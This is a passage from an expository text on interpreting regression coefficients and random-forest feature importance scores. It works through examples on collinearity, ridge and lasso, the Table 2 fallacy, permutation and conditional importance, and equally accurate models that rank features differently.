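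In the example, R² is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the VIF is 10.3. With 100 cases, the variance is 0.636 / 100 × 10.3 = 0.065, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.26. The second weight is −0.21, give or take 0.26, so its sign is uncertain. With uncorrelated features and the same unexplained variance, the standard error would be 0.08. Getting it that low with the correlated features would take about 1,000 cases.

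The sum of the two weights is estimated more precisely than the difference between them. The sum is 0.59 with a standard error of 0.08, while the difference is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.50. Even with 100 cases, a scientist can be confident that the prediction rises when both features rise together. But the scientist can't tell how much of that rise to attribute to each feature, because one seldom changes without the other.

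### Superconductors and glass

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in two physics datasets. One, from Hamidieh's *A Data-Driven Statistical Model for Predicting the Critical Temperature of a Superconductor* (2018), lists 21,263 superconductors with the temperature below which each conducts electricity without resistance. Hamidieh took eight properties of the chemical elements, such as atomic mass and thermal conductivity, and summarized each property in ten ways for every material. Adding the number of elements in the material makes 81 features. Many nearly repeat each other. For an alloy of niobium and palladium, whose thermal conductivities are 54 and 71, the mean is 62.5 and the geometric mean is 61.9.

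The other dataset describes 40,000 particles in computer simulations of a liquid that forms a glass. The target is how far each particle moves on average. The 60 features are six properties of the particle's surroundings, such as density, each averaged over ten distances.

Sharma and colleagues drew 500 resamples of ten cases per feature from each dataset and fitted a regression to each. That is a realistic amount of data for many experiments, but many of the weights varied across resamples by as much as their average size. With 200 cases per feature, they varied much less. The models predicted new cases nearly as well as the training data, with an R² of 0.735 for the superconductors and 0.739 for the glass, so overfitting wasn't a problem.

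But the average weights hardly changed, and they still made little physical sense. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. In the glass data, the weights swung up and down between neighbouring distances. More data makes such weights more precise but no easier to interpret.

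One of the largest weights for the superconductors belonged to the weighted mean of atomic radius, which had a variance inflation factor (VIF) of about 10,000. A common rule of thumb treats a VIF above 10 as a sign of problematic collinearity. The other 80 features predict 99.99 percent of this feature's variation, which makes the error bar on its weight about 100 times as wide as it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with them. The glass data had even higher VIFs.

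Sharma and colleagues think weights are physically meaningful only if similar features get similar weights. That seems too strict, because the difference between two similar features can itself mean something. For example, the mean and geometric mean of the atomic masses are 99.5 and 99.3 for niobium and palladium, whose masses are 93 and 106, but 77.5 and 47.2 for lanthanum and oxygen, whose masses are 139 and 16. The gap between the two means is large when the masses are very unequal, so a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other could measure inequality. A ranking that treats the two weights separately would not show this. The table also has other features that measure the spread of the masses, so the effect of inequality is probably divided among several weights.

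### Why ridge regression gives steadier weights

A common remedy is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, α, times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

w = (C + αI)⁻¹R

where I is the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With a penalty of 0.1, the diagonal entries of C become 1.1, and the weights in the two-feature example are

w₁ = (1.1 × 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.55) / (1.1² − 0.95²) = 0.1375 / 0.3075 = 0.45

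w₂ = (1.1 × 0.55 − 0.95 × 0.60) / (1.1² − 0.95²) = 0.035 / 0.3075 = 0.11

Both weights are now positive. Other penalties give other answers:

| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | Variation accounted for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 36.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | −0.12 | 36.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 30.2 |

The sum and the difference of the weights show why this happens:

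w₁ + w₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / (1 + r + α) = 1.15 / (1.95 + α)

w₁ − w₂ = (R₁ − R₂) / (1 − r + α) = 0.05 / (0.05 + α)

A penalty of 0.1 is small next to 1.95 but twice as large as 0.05. It therefore barely changes the sum, which was already well determined, but cuts the difference from 1.00 to 0.33. With 100 cases, the standard error of the second weight falls from 0.26 to 0.09. With many features, too, the penalty mostly affects differences between the weights of near-copies, which can change a lot with little effect on the predictions.

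The narrower error bar can be misleading. It shows how much the weight would vary between samples at a fixed penalty, but it leaves out the shift from −0.21 to 0.11 that the penalty causes. Even with unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 would give a weight of 0.11.

The penalty also divides weight among near-copies whether or not they all matter. If a table holds identical readings from two thermometers, weights of 0.6 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.3 and 0.3. The squares sum to 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so ridge regression assigns equal weights. With ten thermometers, each would get a tenth of the total, and temperature could fall in the ranking just because the table had more thermometer columns. In the superconductor data, the number of near-copies of each property depends on how Hamidieh chose to summarize it.

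As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the features' plain correlations with the target, 0.60 and 0.55. Sharma and colleagues found that with a penalty of 0.1, the weights in both physics datasets tended to have the same signs as the plain correlations in those datasets. Matching signs make the weights look more sensible, but anyone can calculate the correlations without fitting a model.

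Accuracy doesn't identify the right penalty either. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a similar simulated glass, used 276 features that describe the positions of neighbouring particles. As the penalty was raised through several orders of magnitude, the weights changed erratically while the accuracy stayed almost constant. The paper points out that previous studies of glass had chosen the penalty that predicted best. That is sensible for prediction, but many other penalties would have predicted about as well and led to a different account of the glass.

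### What the lasso leaves out

The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, which makes many weights exactly zero. In the two-feature example, minimising the average squared error plus 0.2 × (|w₁| + |w₂|) gives weights of 0.50 and 0. The model still accounts for 35.0 percent of the variation, and it has only one weight to interpret.

A shorter list is easier to understand, and a scientist can see how much accuracy each extra feature adds. But a weight of zero doesn't mean a feature is unrelated to the target. The second feature has a correlation of 0.55 with the target, and the lasso drops it because it adds little accuracy once the first is included. If a new sample reversed the two correlations, the lasso would keep the second feature and drop the first. In scikit-learn's analysis of the wage data, the lasso dropped either age or experience, and the weights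 of both varied widely when the model was trained on different parts of the survey.

The lasso can also select a symptom instead of its causes. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent causes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a third feature is a symptom that closely follows their sum. Predicting the outcome from the causes takes two weights of 1, for a total of 2. The standardised symptom predicts it almost as well with a single weight of about 1.4, so the lasso will tend to select the symptom.

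In the 2025 glass study, using fewer features made the predictions less accurate. With all 276 features, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the particles' actual movement. The correlation fell to 0.74 with the ten features that the lasso selected, and to 0.61 with five. Several of the short models included two features that had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so one of the two was nearly redundant. The ten-feature model included a measure of how many small particles lie about 0.7 units away. The eight-feature model replaced it with the same measure at 0.8 units, but this change isn't evidence that the second distance matters more physically.

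A single feature designed by physicists predicted movement better than the lasso's best five. It measures how efficiently the particles around a given particle pack together, and its correlation with movement was about 0.65. It wasn't among the 276 features the lasso could choose from. When features are this redundant, a scientist may learn more by thinking of a better feature than by shortening the list.

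### The Table 2 fallacy

Coefficients in the same model may need different interpretations, even if they are all stable and precise. Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list every coefficient from one regression in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading all of those coefficients as the same kind of causal effect.

Take three variables: smoking, lung disease and death from an infection. Suppose that lung disease causes 20 extra deaths per 1,000 people. Smoking causes 5 extra deaths directly and also raises the chance of lung disease by 30 percentage points. If nothing else is involved, a regression of deaths on both features gives these coefficients:

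deaths per 1,000 = constant + 20 × lung disease + 5 × smoking

The coefficient of 20 is the whole effect of lung disease. The coefficient of 5 is only part of the effect of smoking, because it compares smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health. The whole effect of smoking is 5 + 0.3 × 20, or 11 deaths per 1,000. No single regression gives both whole effects, because an analyst has to leave lung disease out to find the effect of smoking but keep smoking in to find the effect of lung disease. A regression without smoking would overstate the effect of lung disease, since people with lung disease are more likely to smoke.

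An unmeasured variable can make one coefficient wrong without affecting the other. Suppose poverty makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to die, but affects lung disease only through smoking. The coefficient for lung disease is still 20, because the regression compares people with the same smoking habits, but the coefficient for smoking now includes some of the effect of poverty. Westreich and Greenland show the same pattern in an example about HIV, smoking and stroke.

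A real case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, analysed the records of 17 million adults in England, 10,926 of whom had died of COVID-19. They used a survival model, which adds up weighted features like a linear model and gives each result as a hazard ratio. A ratio below 1 means a lower death rate. The ratio for current smokers depended on what else was in the model:

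| Other features in the model | Hazard ratio for current smoking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98–1.18 |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90–1.06 |
| All the risk factors | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |

Anyone who read the last row as a causal effect would conclude that smoking protects people from dying of COVID-19. The interval lies entirely below 1 and is narrow because there are so many records, but that precision doesn't make the estimate causal. Williamson and colleagues warned against this reading because smoking can cause some of the diseases in the full model. *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* (Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden, 2021) still cited the study as an example of the Table 2 fallacy.

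Epidemiologists disagree about whether to report the other coefficients. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, says they are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if researchers make clear which kind of effect each one is, or fit a separate model for each feature. Their approach seems better because another researcher may need the direct effect of smoking.

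The fallacy shows that being able to read a formula is not enough to interpret it. Tennant (2020) subtitled *Table 2 Fallacy*, a talk at the Royal Statistical Society, "Or why interpretation needs more than transparency". Every number in the smoking formula is visible and correct, but to interpret them a reader also needs to know that smoking causes lung disease and not the other way round.

### When to trust a coefficient

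A scientist should check that the change a coefficient describes is possible before relying on it as a description of the data. Under the rule in the wage data, nobody can get older without gaining education or experience, so the coefficient for age describes an impossible change. If the change is possible, the scientist should also check whether the feature varies enough independently of the others. A low VIF suggests that it does, as does a weight that stays about the same when the model is refitted to resampled data or with another sensible set of features. If several features are near-copies, it is safer to interpret their combined effect, or to choose one of them for scientific reasons before fitting the model.

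For the coefficients to be a good summary, the relationship should also be close to linear. Hamidieh's linear regression had an R² of 0.74 for superconductors outside the training data, while boosted trees reached 0.92 with the same features. The linear weights therefore average over important curves and interactions, and would summarize them poorly even if the features were uncorrelated.

To interpret a coefficient causally, a scientist has to choose one feature to study, include in the model whatever affects both that feature and the outcome, and leave out the feature's consequences. *Reflection on modern methods* points out that studying a different feature generally requires a different model. Important causes may also be missing from the data. For example, if people with more ability stay in education longer and would earn more anyway, but the data don't include ability, even a stable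 coefficient for education exaggerates how much a year of education raises wages.

Experiments can remove many of these difficulties. If the features in the two-feature example were uncorrelated, their weights would be 0.60 and 0.55, and dropping one feature would leave the other's weight unchanged. An experimenter can make features uncorrelated by setting each one at random, independently of the others, which also breaks their links with unmeasured causes. Chemists who test Hammett's equation come close to this by changing one substituent at a time.

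Changing one feature of a superconductor at a time is hard, because replacing one element with another changes the atomic mass, radius and conductivity together. In 1950, physicists varied the mass almost by itself by comparing samples of mercury made from different isotopes, which differ in mass but are chemically almost identical. The heavier samples became superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, which was early evidence that atomic vibrations are involved in superconductivity.

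## What the importance scores of a random forest show

A random forest has no coefficients, so scientists who want to learn from one usually rely on importance scores. Several algorithms compute these scores, and they can rank the same features differently even when used correctly.

### Adding up the gains from cuts

When the software builds a tree, it looks for the cut that most reduces the error. Impurity importance credits that reduction to the feature used for the cut:

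impurity importance of a feature = sum of the gains from all cuts on it, averaged over the trees

For a numerical outcome, the gain is the fall in total squared error:

gain = (n₁ × n₂ / n) × (mean₁ − mean₂)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two new groups, and n is their sum. The first cut in the New York tree separated 77 cooler days, averaging 27 parts per billion of ozone, from 34 hotter days averaging 77. Its gain is (77 × 34 / 111) × 50², or about 59,000, all of which counts toward temperature's importance score. For yes-or-no outcomes, the software usually replaces squared error with Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" cases in the group. It is 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed and 0 when all cases have the same outcome.

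This score takes almost no extra computing, because the software has already calculated the gains. But the gains come from the training data and are never negative, so even a feature with no predictive value usually gets a positive score if the trees split on it.

Some worthless features also score much higher than others. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases with a coin-flip outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories.

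These features score higher because they give the software more cuts to choose from. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, four categories in 7 ways, and twenty in 524,287 ways. Suppose 120 patients fall into 20 categories of six, and each patient has a 50 percent chance of dying whatever the category. The death rate will be about 73 percent in the categories where most patients happened to die and about 27 percent in those where most survived. The software can put these categories on opposite sides of a cut and record a large gain. With two categories of 60 patients each, the death rates would usually differ by less than 10 percentage points.

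Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative, so that the outcome was "yes" in 30 percent of one category and 70 percent of the other. The feature still did not stand out in impurity importance. The bias also made the predictions worse. The standard forest was wrong in 40 percent of new cases, while a forest that selected features with less bias was wrong in 34 percent.

That fairer forest tests whether each feature is associated with the outcome, allowing for its number of categories, before looking for a cut. It also trains each tree on a random 63 percent of the cases. Standard forests draw cases with replacement, so some cases appear two or three times, which exaggerates chance patterns. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, corrected the impurity score itself. Their version no longer favours features with many categories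 and is almost as fast to compute as the original.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is the shuffling score that Breiman used for the hepatitis patients. The software shuffles one column, leaves the others alone and runs the same forest again:

permutation importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

In a random forest, the software usually tests each tree on the cases its random sample left out, so a worthless feature scores about zero on average. This is a clear advantage over impurity importance.

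But a single analysis can differ a lot from the average. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, permutation scores varied most for uninformative features with many categories. Trees tend to use these features near the top, where a cut affects many cases, so shuffling them can change many predictions. When the informative feature separated the outcomes by 40 to 60 percent, the standard forest ranked it first in only 41 percent of simulations, compared with 73 percent for the fairer forest.

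A popular R package also divides each permutation score by its standard error by default. The scaled score depends on the number of trees, so Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting its size.

For a linear model, nobody needs to shuffle anything. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the average rise in squared error:

permutation importance = 2 × weight² × variance of the feature

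This explains the scores of 4 and 2 in the noise example, where both weights had a size of 1 and the variances were 2 and 1. It also shows that the score in that case measures how much the model uses the feature. The target affects the score only through its influence on the weight.

### Cases that cannot exist

Permutation scores can mislead people when features are correlated. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The forest then has to predict outcomes for combinations it never saw in training, and its errors on them count towards the score.

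Suppose an outcome equals x₁, which runs from 0 to 1, and x₂ has no effect but is usually close to x₁. A tree can then predict fairly well by cutting on either feature. If both are 0.1 in one case, shuffling x₂ might change it to 0.9. Trees that cut on x₁ still predict about 0.1, but trees that cut on x₂ predict about 0.9. The forest's average prediction is now too high, so x₂ gets a positive importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

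Hooker and Mentch tested importance scores on 2,000 simulated cases with ten features. The first five features had the same effect on the outcome, and the first two had a correlation of about 0.9. The scores from both random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20 percent larger. When all the features were independent, the ranking was correct. Linear models gave the correct ranking in both situations because they extend the same straight line into regions without data.

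Part of the problem arises earlier, while the software is building the trees. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome from this formula:

outcome = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 0x₄ − 5x₅ − 5x₆ − 2x₇ + random variation

The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. x₄ had no effect on the outcome, but it was correlated with the first three features, whose effects were 5, 5 and 2, so its covariance with the outcome was 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2), or 10.8. The covariance for x₅ was smaller in size, at −5. When several features were available for the first cut of a tree, the software picked x₄ more often than x₅.

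A high permutation score for x₄ would still describe the forest correctly, since the forest does use x₄. But it would not show that x₄ matters more than x₅ to the outcome.

Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose ways to avoid creating impossible cases when shuffling features. One method converts each feature's values to ranks and then to positions on a bell curve. It predicts one feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original units. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, the new cases stayed among the real ones. The researchers prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the original data if the converted features are jointly normal. That condition will often fail, and a feature such as blood group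 has no natural order to convert into ranks.

### Keeping the other features in view

Restricting the shuffle does more than remove impossible cases. It also changes what the score measures, because the replacement value now keeps whatever the other features reveal about the original. The score becomes a measure of what the feature adds to the others:

conditional importance = error after replacing the feature with a random value typical of cases with the same other features − error before

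Strobl and colleagues illustrate the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but those that treat sicker patients have more of both. Once severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of deaths. It would get a high permutation score only if the forest used it as a stand-in for severity, and its conditional score would be about zero.

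Another approach is to remove the feature altogether and train a new forest:

leave-out importance = error of a forest trained without the feature − error of the full forest

Retraining the forest without a feature's column avoids impossible cases and doesn't require a model of how the features vary together, but it means training one more forest for each feature. Hooker and Mentch also describe a version that shuffles the column before training the new forest, which keeps the number of columns the same.

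The previous section's two features, with a correlation of 0.95, show how far these scores can differ. Least squares gave them weights of 0.79 and −0.21. The target has a variance of 1, so predicting the average for every case gives a squared error of 1. If the features are jointly normal, the scores are:

| Score | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 1.26 | 0.08 |
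| Conditional importance | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Leave-out importance | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fall in error from using only this feature | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the first feature raises the error from 0.64 to 1.90, which is nearly twice the error of a model with no features. But a model refitted without that feature would do hardly any worse, because the second feature can replace it. The conditional scores are twice the leave-out scores because replacing a value at random both removes the right value and adds a wrong one.

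Someone who saw only the leave-out scores might conclude that neither feature matters, though removing both would raise the error by 0.36. The problem is worse when features are perfectly correlated. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) point out in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* that the conditional importance of such features is zero, however much they reveal about the outcome. Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling correlated features together and then retraining the model.

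### What a positive score can establish

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains which conclusions about the data each score supports. In its example, a doctor who has measured several substances in the blood may want to know whether one of them is associated with a disease, or whether measuring it improves a prediction that already uses all the others, and no single score can answer both questions.

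A positive permutation score doesn't establish either. Suppose that x₁ and the target y are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Consider the model

prediction = x₁ − x₂

The two features cancel, so the prediction is always 0 and the average squared error is the variance of y, which is 1. Once x₁ is shuffled, it no longer cancels x₂, and the error becomes y − shuffled x₁ + x₂. These three quantities are independent, so their variances add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The permutation importance of x₁ is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, even though x₁ is unrelated to the target.

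Software can produce a similar model unintentionally, and high accuracy does not rule this out. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated cases that included two nearly identical features unrelated to the target. The fitted formula contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which cancelled in the unshuffled data, and the model accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the test data. Shuffling either feature would raise the squared error by about 2 × 0.36², or 0.26, which is 25 times the model's actual error.

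Conditional importance correctly gives x₁ a score of zero in the example. Given x₂, x₁ has only one possible value, so the replacement is always the same as the original. In general, if a feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide, a properly drawn replacement doesn't change the relationship between the features and the target. Any model's error then stays the same on average. A positive conditional score therefore shows that the feature adds information, provided that the replacement values are realistic and the score isn't positive by chance.

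A positive leave-out score supports the same conclusion, but only if both models are the best possible for their features. An analyst can check whether a feature by itself is associated with the target by training a model on that feature alone and comparing it with a model that always predicts the average. An ordinary test of association is often simpler.

### Two switches and one light

A hallway light with a switch at each end is an example of exclusive or. The light is on when exactly one switch is up:

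| Switch A | Switch B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, neither alone helps predict the outcome. A model that follows the rule is never wrong, but shuffling switch A's values makes it wrong half the time. So does replacing them with values drawn conditional on the other switch, or leaving A out. A's importance score is therefore 0.5 by all three methods.

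In a single tree, impurity importance makes one of two equally important switches appear worthless. If the tree happens to cut first on A, the gain is zero. The next cut, on B, separates the cases perfectly, so B gets all the importance. If the tree starts with B, A gets it instead. Averaging many trees evens this out.

Ewald and colleagues use an exclusive-or example to show that permutation importance can be positive for a feature that has no association with the target on its own, even when the features are independent. The positive score is correct because the target depends on the feature in combination with another, but it doesn't measure the feature's own association with the target.

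### Two rankings of bicycle rentals

Ewald and colleagues also trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rental records, with 12 features such as temperature, season and humidity. It predicted well, with an R² of 0.90 on test data. They ranked the features by permutation importance and by leave-out importance, and the two rankings differed.

Temperature and season were among the six most important features in both lists. The paper is inconsistent about the rest of the leave-out list. Its introduction includes humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011, but a later passage gives weather, month, wind speed and day of the week instead.

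The permutation ranking shows which columns this particular forest uses most. If the temperature sensor broke and sent random readings, the forest's predictions would get much worse. The leave-out ranking is more useful for deciding what to record, because a new forest trained without temperature readings could use season and month to estimate much of what temperature reveals.

Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high in hourly rental data when they shuffled its values and used the original forest, but quite low when they trained a new forest after shuffling. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest permutation scores might have chosen temperature and dropped the year, which was harder to replace with the other features.

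Ewald and colleagues conclude from the leave-out scores that at least six features add information about rentals. That is plausible, but the forest may not be the best possible model, and a small positive score can arise by chance. They also warn that the top features in the permutation ranking might not be associated with rentals at all. They are right that the score alone can't rule this out, but a quick plot of rentals against temperature would show whether those two are associated.

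Neither ranking shows how many more bicycles people would rent if a day were warmer, partly because warm days differ from cold ones in other ways, such as hours of daylight and school holidays.

### One forest, a method or the world

An analyst has to decide what a score should describe before estimating how uncertain it is. In *xplainfi*, a paper about an R package, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a score could describe.

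Model importance describes one fitted forest, so it might suit a hospital that already uses one. The analyst keeps the forest fixed and compares the error for each test patient before and after shuffling the feature's values. If the error rises by an average of 0.02 over 400 patients, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2 / √400 = 0.01 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.04. This interval accounts for chance variation in which patients were in the test data, but not in which patients were used to train the forest.

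Learner importance describes what a method, such as a random forest, tends to rely on when trained on datasets of a certain size. The analyst repeatedly divides the data into training and test cases, trains a new forest each time and looks at how much the scores vary. These forests share most of their training cases, so treating the scores as independent would make the interval too narrow. A standard correction allows for this. With 25 divisions, each using 90 percent of the cases for training, the variance of the average score is

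variance of the scores × (1/25 + 10/90)

instead of the variance of the scores × 1/25. The interval becomes almost twice as wide.

The third possibility is importance for the data-generating process, or how much the best possible prediction depends on the feature. Scientists usually want this kind of importance, but nobody has the best possible predictor. Burk and colleagues suggest approximating it by tuning and combining many kinds of model, then estimating uncertainty as for learner importance. Ewald and colleagues are uneasy about this approach because the most powerful combinations can contain almost any interaction, and the effect of these interactions on importance scores is poorly understood. The uncertainty interval could also be narrow even if every model had missed the same pattern.

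Analysts should compute the scores on cases outside the training data. If the forest has used a feature to memorize noise, shuffling that feature will lower accuracy on the training data even when the feature is unrelated to the outcome. Analysts can also estimate what scores arise by chance by repeatedly shuffling the outcome instead of a feature, training a new forest each time and recording its scores. A feature's real score should be well above the scores it gets in these runs. This comparison helps with the bias towards features with many categories, because such features also score high when the outcome is random.

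Testing many features also produces false positives. If none of the 81 features in the superconductor table mattered, tests at the usual 5 percent level would still flag about four of them on average. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the share of discoveries that are false in exploratory work, and the chance of even one false discovery when researchers want to confirm a claim.

None of these intervals can correct a badly chosen score. In the example where x₁ and x₂ cancel, more test cases would give a more precise estimate of the score, 2, for a feature unrelated to the target.

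### What a score of zero shows

Scientists often use importance scores to decide which features to ignore. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature may have no influence on a model's calculations, no association with the outcome, no information beyond what the other features provide, no effect on the lowest error a type of model can reach, or no causal effect. It can be irrelevant in one of these senses and important in another.

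A leave-out score of zero, calculated with unlimited data, shows only that the chosen type of model can predict equally well without the feature. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. If the table includes blood pressure after treatment, the drug column adds nothing to the prediction and scores zero, even though the drug prevents strokes.

A feature's score also depends on the type of model. Suppose the outcome and x₂ both equal x₁². Since x₂ contains no information that x₁ lacks, a flexible model could do without it. A linear model can't square x₁, so it needs x₂, which gets a high leave-out score.

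A feature that affects the outcome can also score zero because of how error is measured. For example, a treatment might raise blood pressure in half of patients and lower it by the same amount in the other half, with nothing in the table to predict which. The average stays the same, so the best prediction under squared error ignores the treatment, and every score based on that error is zero. A model that predicted the whole range of likely blood pressures would have to use the treatment. Ewald and colleagues prove that zero scores are more informative when a model predicts full probabilities and is the best possible one, though permutation importance needs further assumptions about the features.

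An impurity importance of zero has no clear meaning. If two features are identical, some trees may split on one and some on the other, which gives both a positive score even though neither adds information once the other is known. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't match any single definition of irrelevance.

They also ran simulations with six structured features and twelve that were pure noise. When the six came in nearly identical pairs, with both members contributing to the outcome, each one's leave-out score was too small to distinguish from chance variation in the scores of the noise features. Permutation importance gave high scores to both members of each pair. In another simulation, pairs of features worked like the two light switches. Leaving one out should have made the predictions much worse, but it made little difference because the boosted trees hadn't learned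 the pattern.

This framework helps people who want to know whether a feature matters at all, but it doesn't justify ranking features by the size of their scores. Real estimates are almost never exactly zero, and scientists usually care about the difference between a large effect and a tiny one.

### A score that ignores duplicates

Janssen and colleagues argue that a score meant to explain data shouldn't fall because someone adds a copy of the feature being scored. Their alternative, ultra-marginal feature importance, removes from every other feature the part that the scored feature can predict. It then compares the accuracy of models with and without the scored feature.

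When the software scores the first of two identical thermometers, it removes from the second everything the first can predict. Nothing remains, so the first gets full credit for the information about ozone. The second gets full credit in the same way. The switches are independent, so there is nothing to remove, and each scores 0.5. In the earlier noise example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, removing x₂ from x₁ leaves s. Since s predicts the target perfectly, the suppressor variable x₂ scores zero.

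The method therefore gives sensible results in three cases that are difficult for other scores. But Janssen and colleagues prove its main properties only for features and outcomes that are jointly normal, and removing shared information without losing anything else is difficult in general. The method also assigns importance to symptoms of the outcome and to features that merely share a cause with it. Scientists who use SHAP also have to choose which question they want the scores to answer.

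### Matching the score to the question

The scores below need test data and an estimate of uncertainty. The last question needs evidence that none of them provides.

| Question | Suitable score or method | Main assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does this forest use most? | Permutation importance | Correlated features can produce impossible cases; a high score doesn't establish a link with the outcome |
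| Is the feature informative by itself? | A model with only that feature, or a test of association | The model or test must be able to detect the pattern; it misses features that matter only in combination |
| Does the feature add information to the others? | Conditional importance | Replacement values must be realistic; exact copies all score zero |
| How much accuracy would be lost without the feature? | Leave-out importance | The answer applies to the chosen type of model; near-copies score low |
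| Does a group of correlated features matter? | Leave out the whole group and retrain | Someone must choose the group; the result doesn't divide credit within it |
| Is the feature linked to the outcome, even if other features duplicate it? | Ultra-marginal feature importance | The software must remove shared information without losing the rest; symptoms also score |
| Which of many features deserve a closer look? | Corrected impurity importance | It is fast, but copies share the credit and a high score has no precise meaning |
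| Would changing the feature change the outcome? | An experiment, or causal analysis with a justified causal graph | An experiment must change the feature without changing other causes; causal analysis depends on the graph being right |

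## When equally accurate models rank the features differently

An importance score describes only one model, even if the score is suitable and calculated correctly. Another scientist may fit an equally accurate model to the same data and get a different ranking of the features.

### Four rules for a hundred patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, half of whom died. The records show whether each patient had a fever and whether they had a fast pulse.

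| Fever | Fast pulse | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | No | 4 | 36 |

One analyst predicts death for everyone with a fever. This rule is wrong about 9 patients with a fever who survived and 9 without one who died, or 18 in all. Another analyst predicts death for everyone with a fast pulse and is also wrong about 18. Two more rules do equally well, and no rule based on these features does better. The table shows how many extra errors each rule makes, on average, after someone shuffles one of the columns:

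| Predict death if the patient has | Errors | Importance of fever | Importance of pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fever | 18 | 32 | 0 |
| A fast pulse | 18 | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Either | 18 | 16 | 16 |

Each score is correct for its rule, but fever and pulse are equally informative in these records, so the gap between 32 and 0 comes entirely from the analyst's choice of rule. Someone studying only the fever rule couldn't tell that a pulse rule would have done as well.

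Such conflicts are common. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on equally good models and cite several studies in which these models gave conflicting feature scores. They note that the choice between these models can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices.

### Gene signatures for breast cancer

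Cancer researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s. They had begun measuring the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour at once, and several teams looked for a "signature", a list of genes whose activity predicts how a patient will fare. The signatures predicted well but had few genes in common. One team's list of 456 genes shared only 17 with another team's list of 231.

The teams had studied different patients with different equipment and methods, which might have explained the disagreement. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) removed these differences by applying one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The method ranks genes by their correlation with whether the cancer spread within five years, then builds a predictor from the top 70. The researchers trained on 77 of the patients and found seven other sets of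 70 genes that predicted as well as the top 70. The lowest-ranked of these sets held genes 701 to 770.

They repeated the exercise with 1,000 random divisions of the patients. In more than 70 percent of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70. Each division left only 19 patients for testing, so one misclassified patient changed the error rate by about 5 percentage points. A larger test might have shown that some of these sets differ in accuracy.

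The ranking was also unstable. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and ranked the genes each time. Any two draws shared at least 58 patients, but their top-70 lists had an average of 33.7 genes in common. When they drew patients with replacement, to imitate separate groups, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

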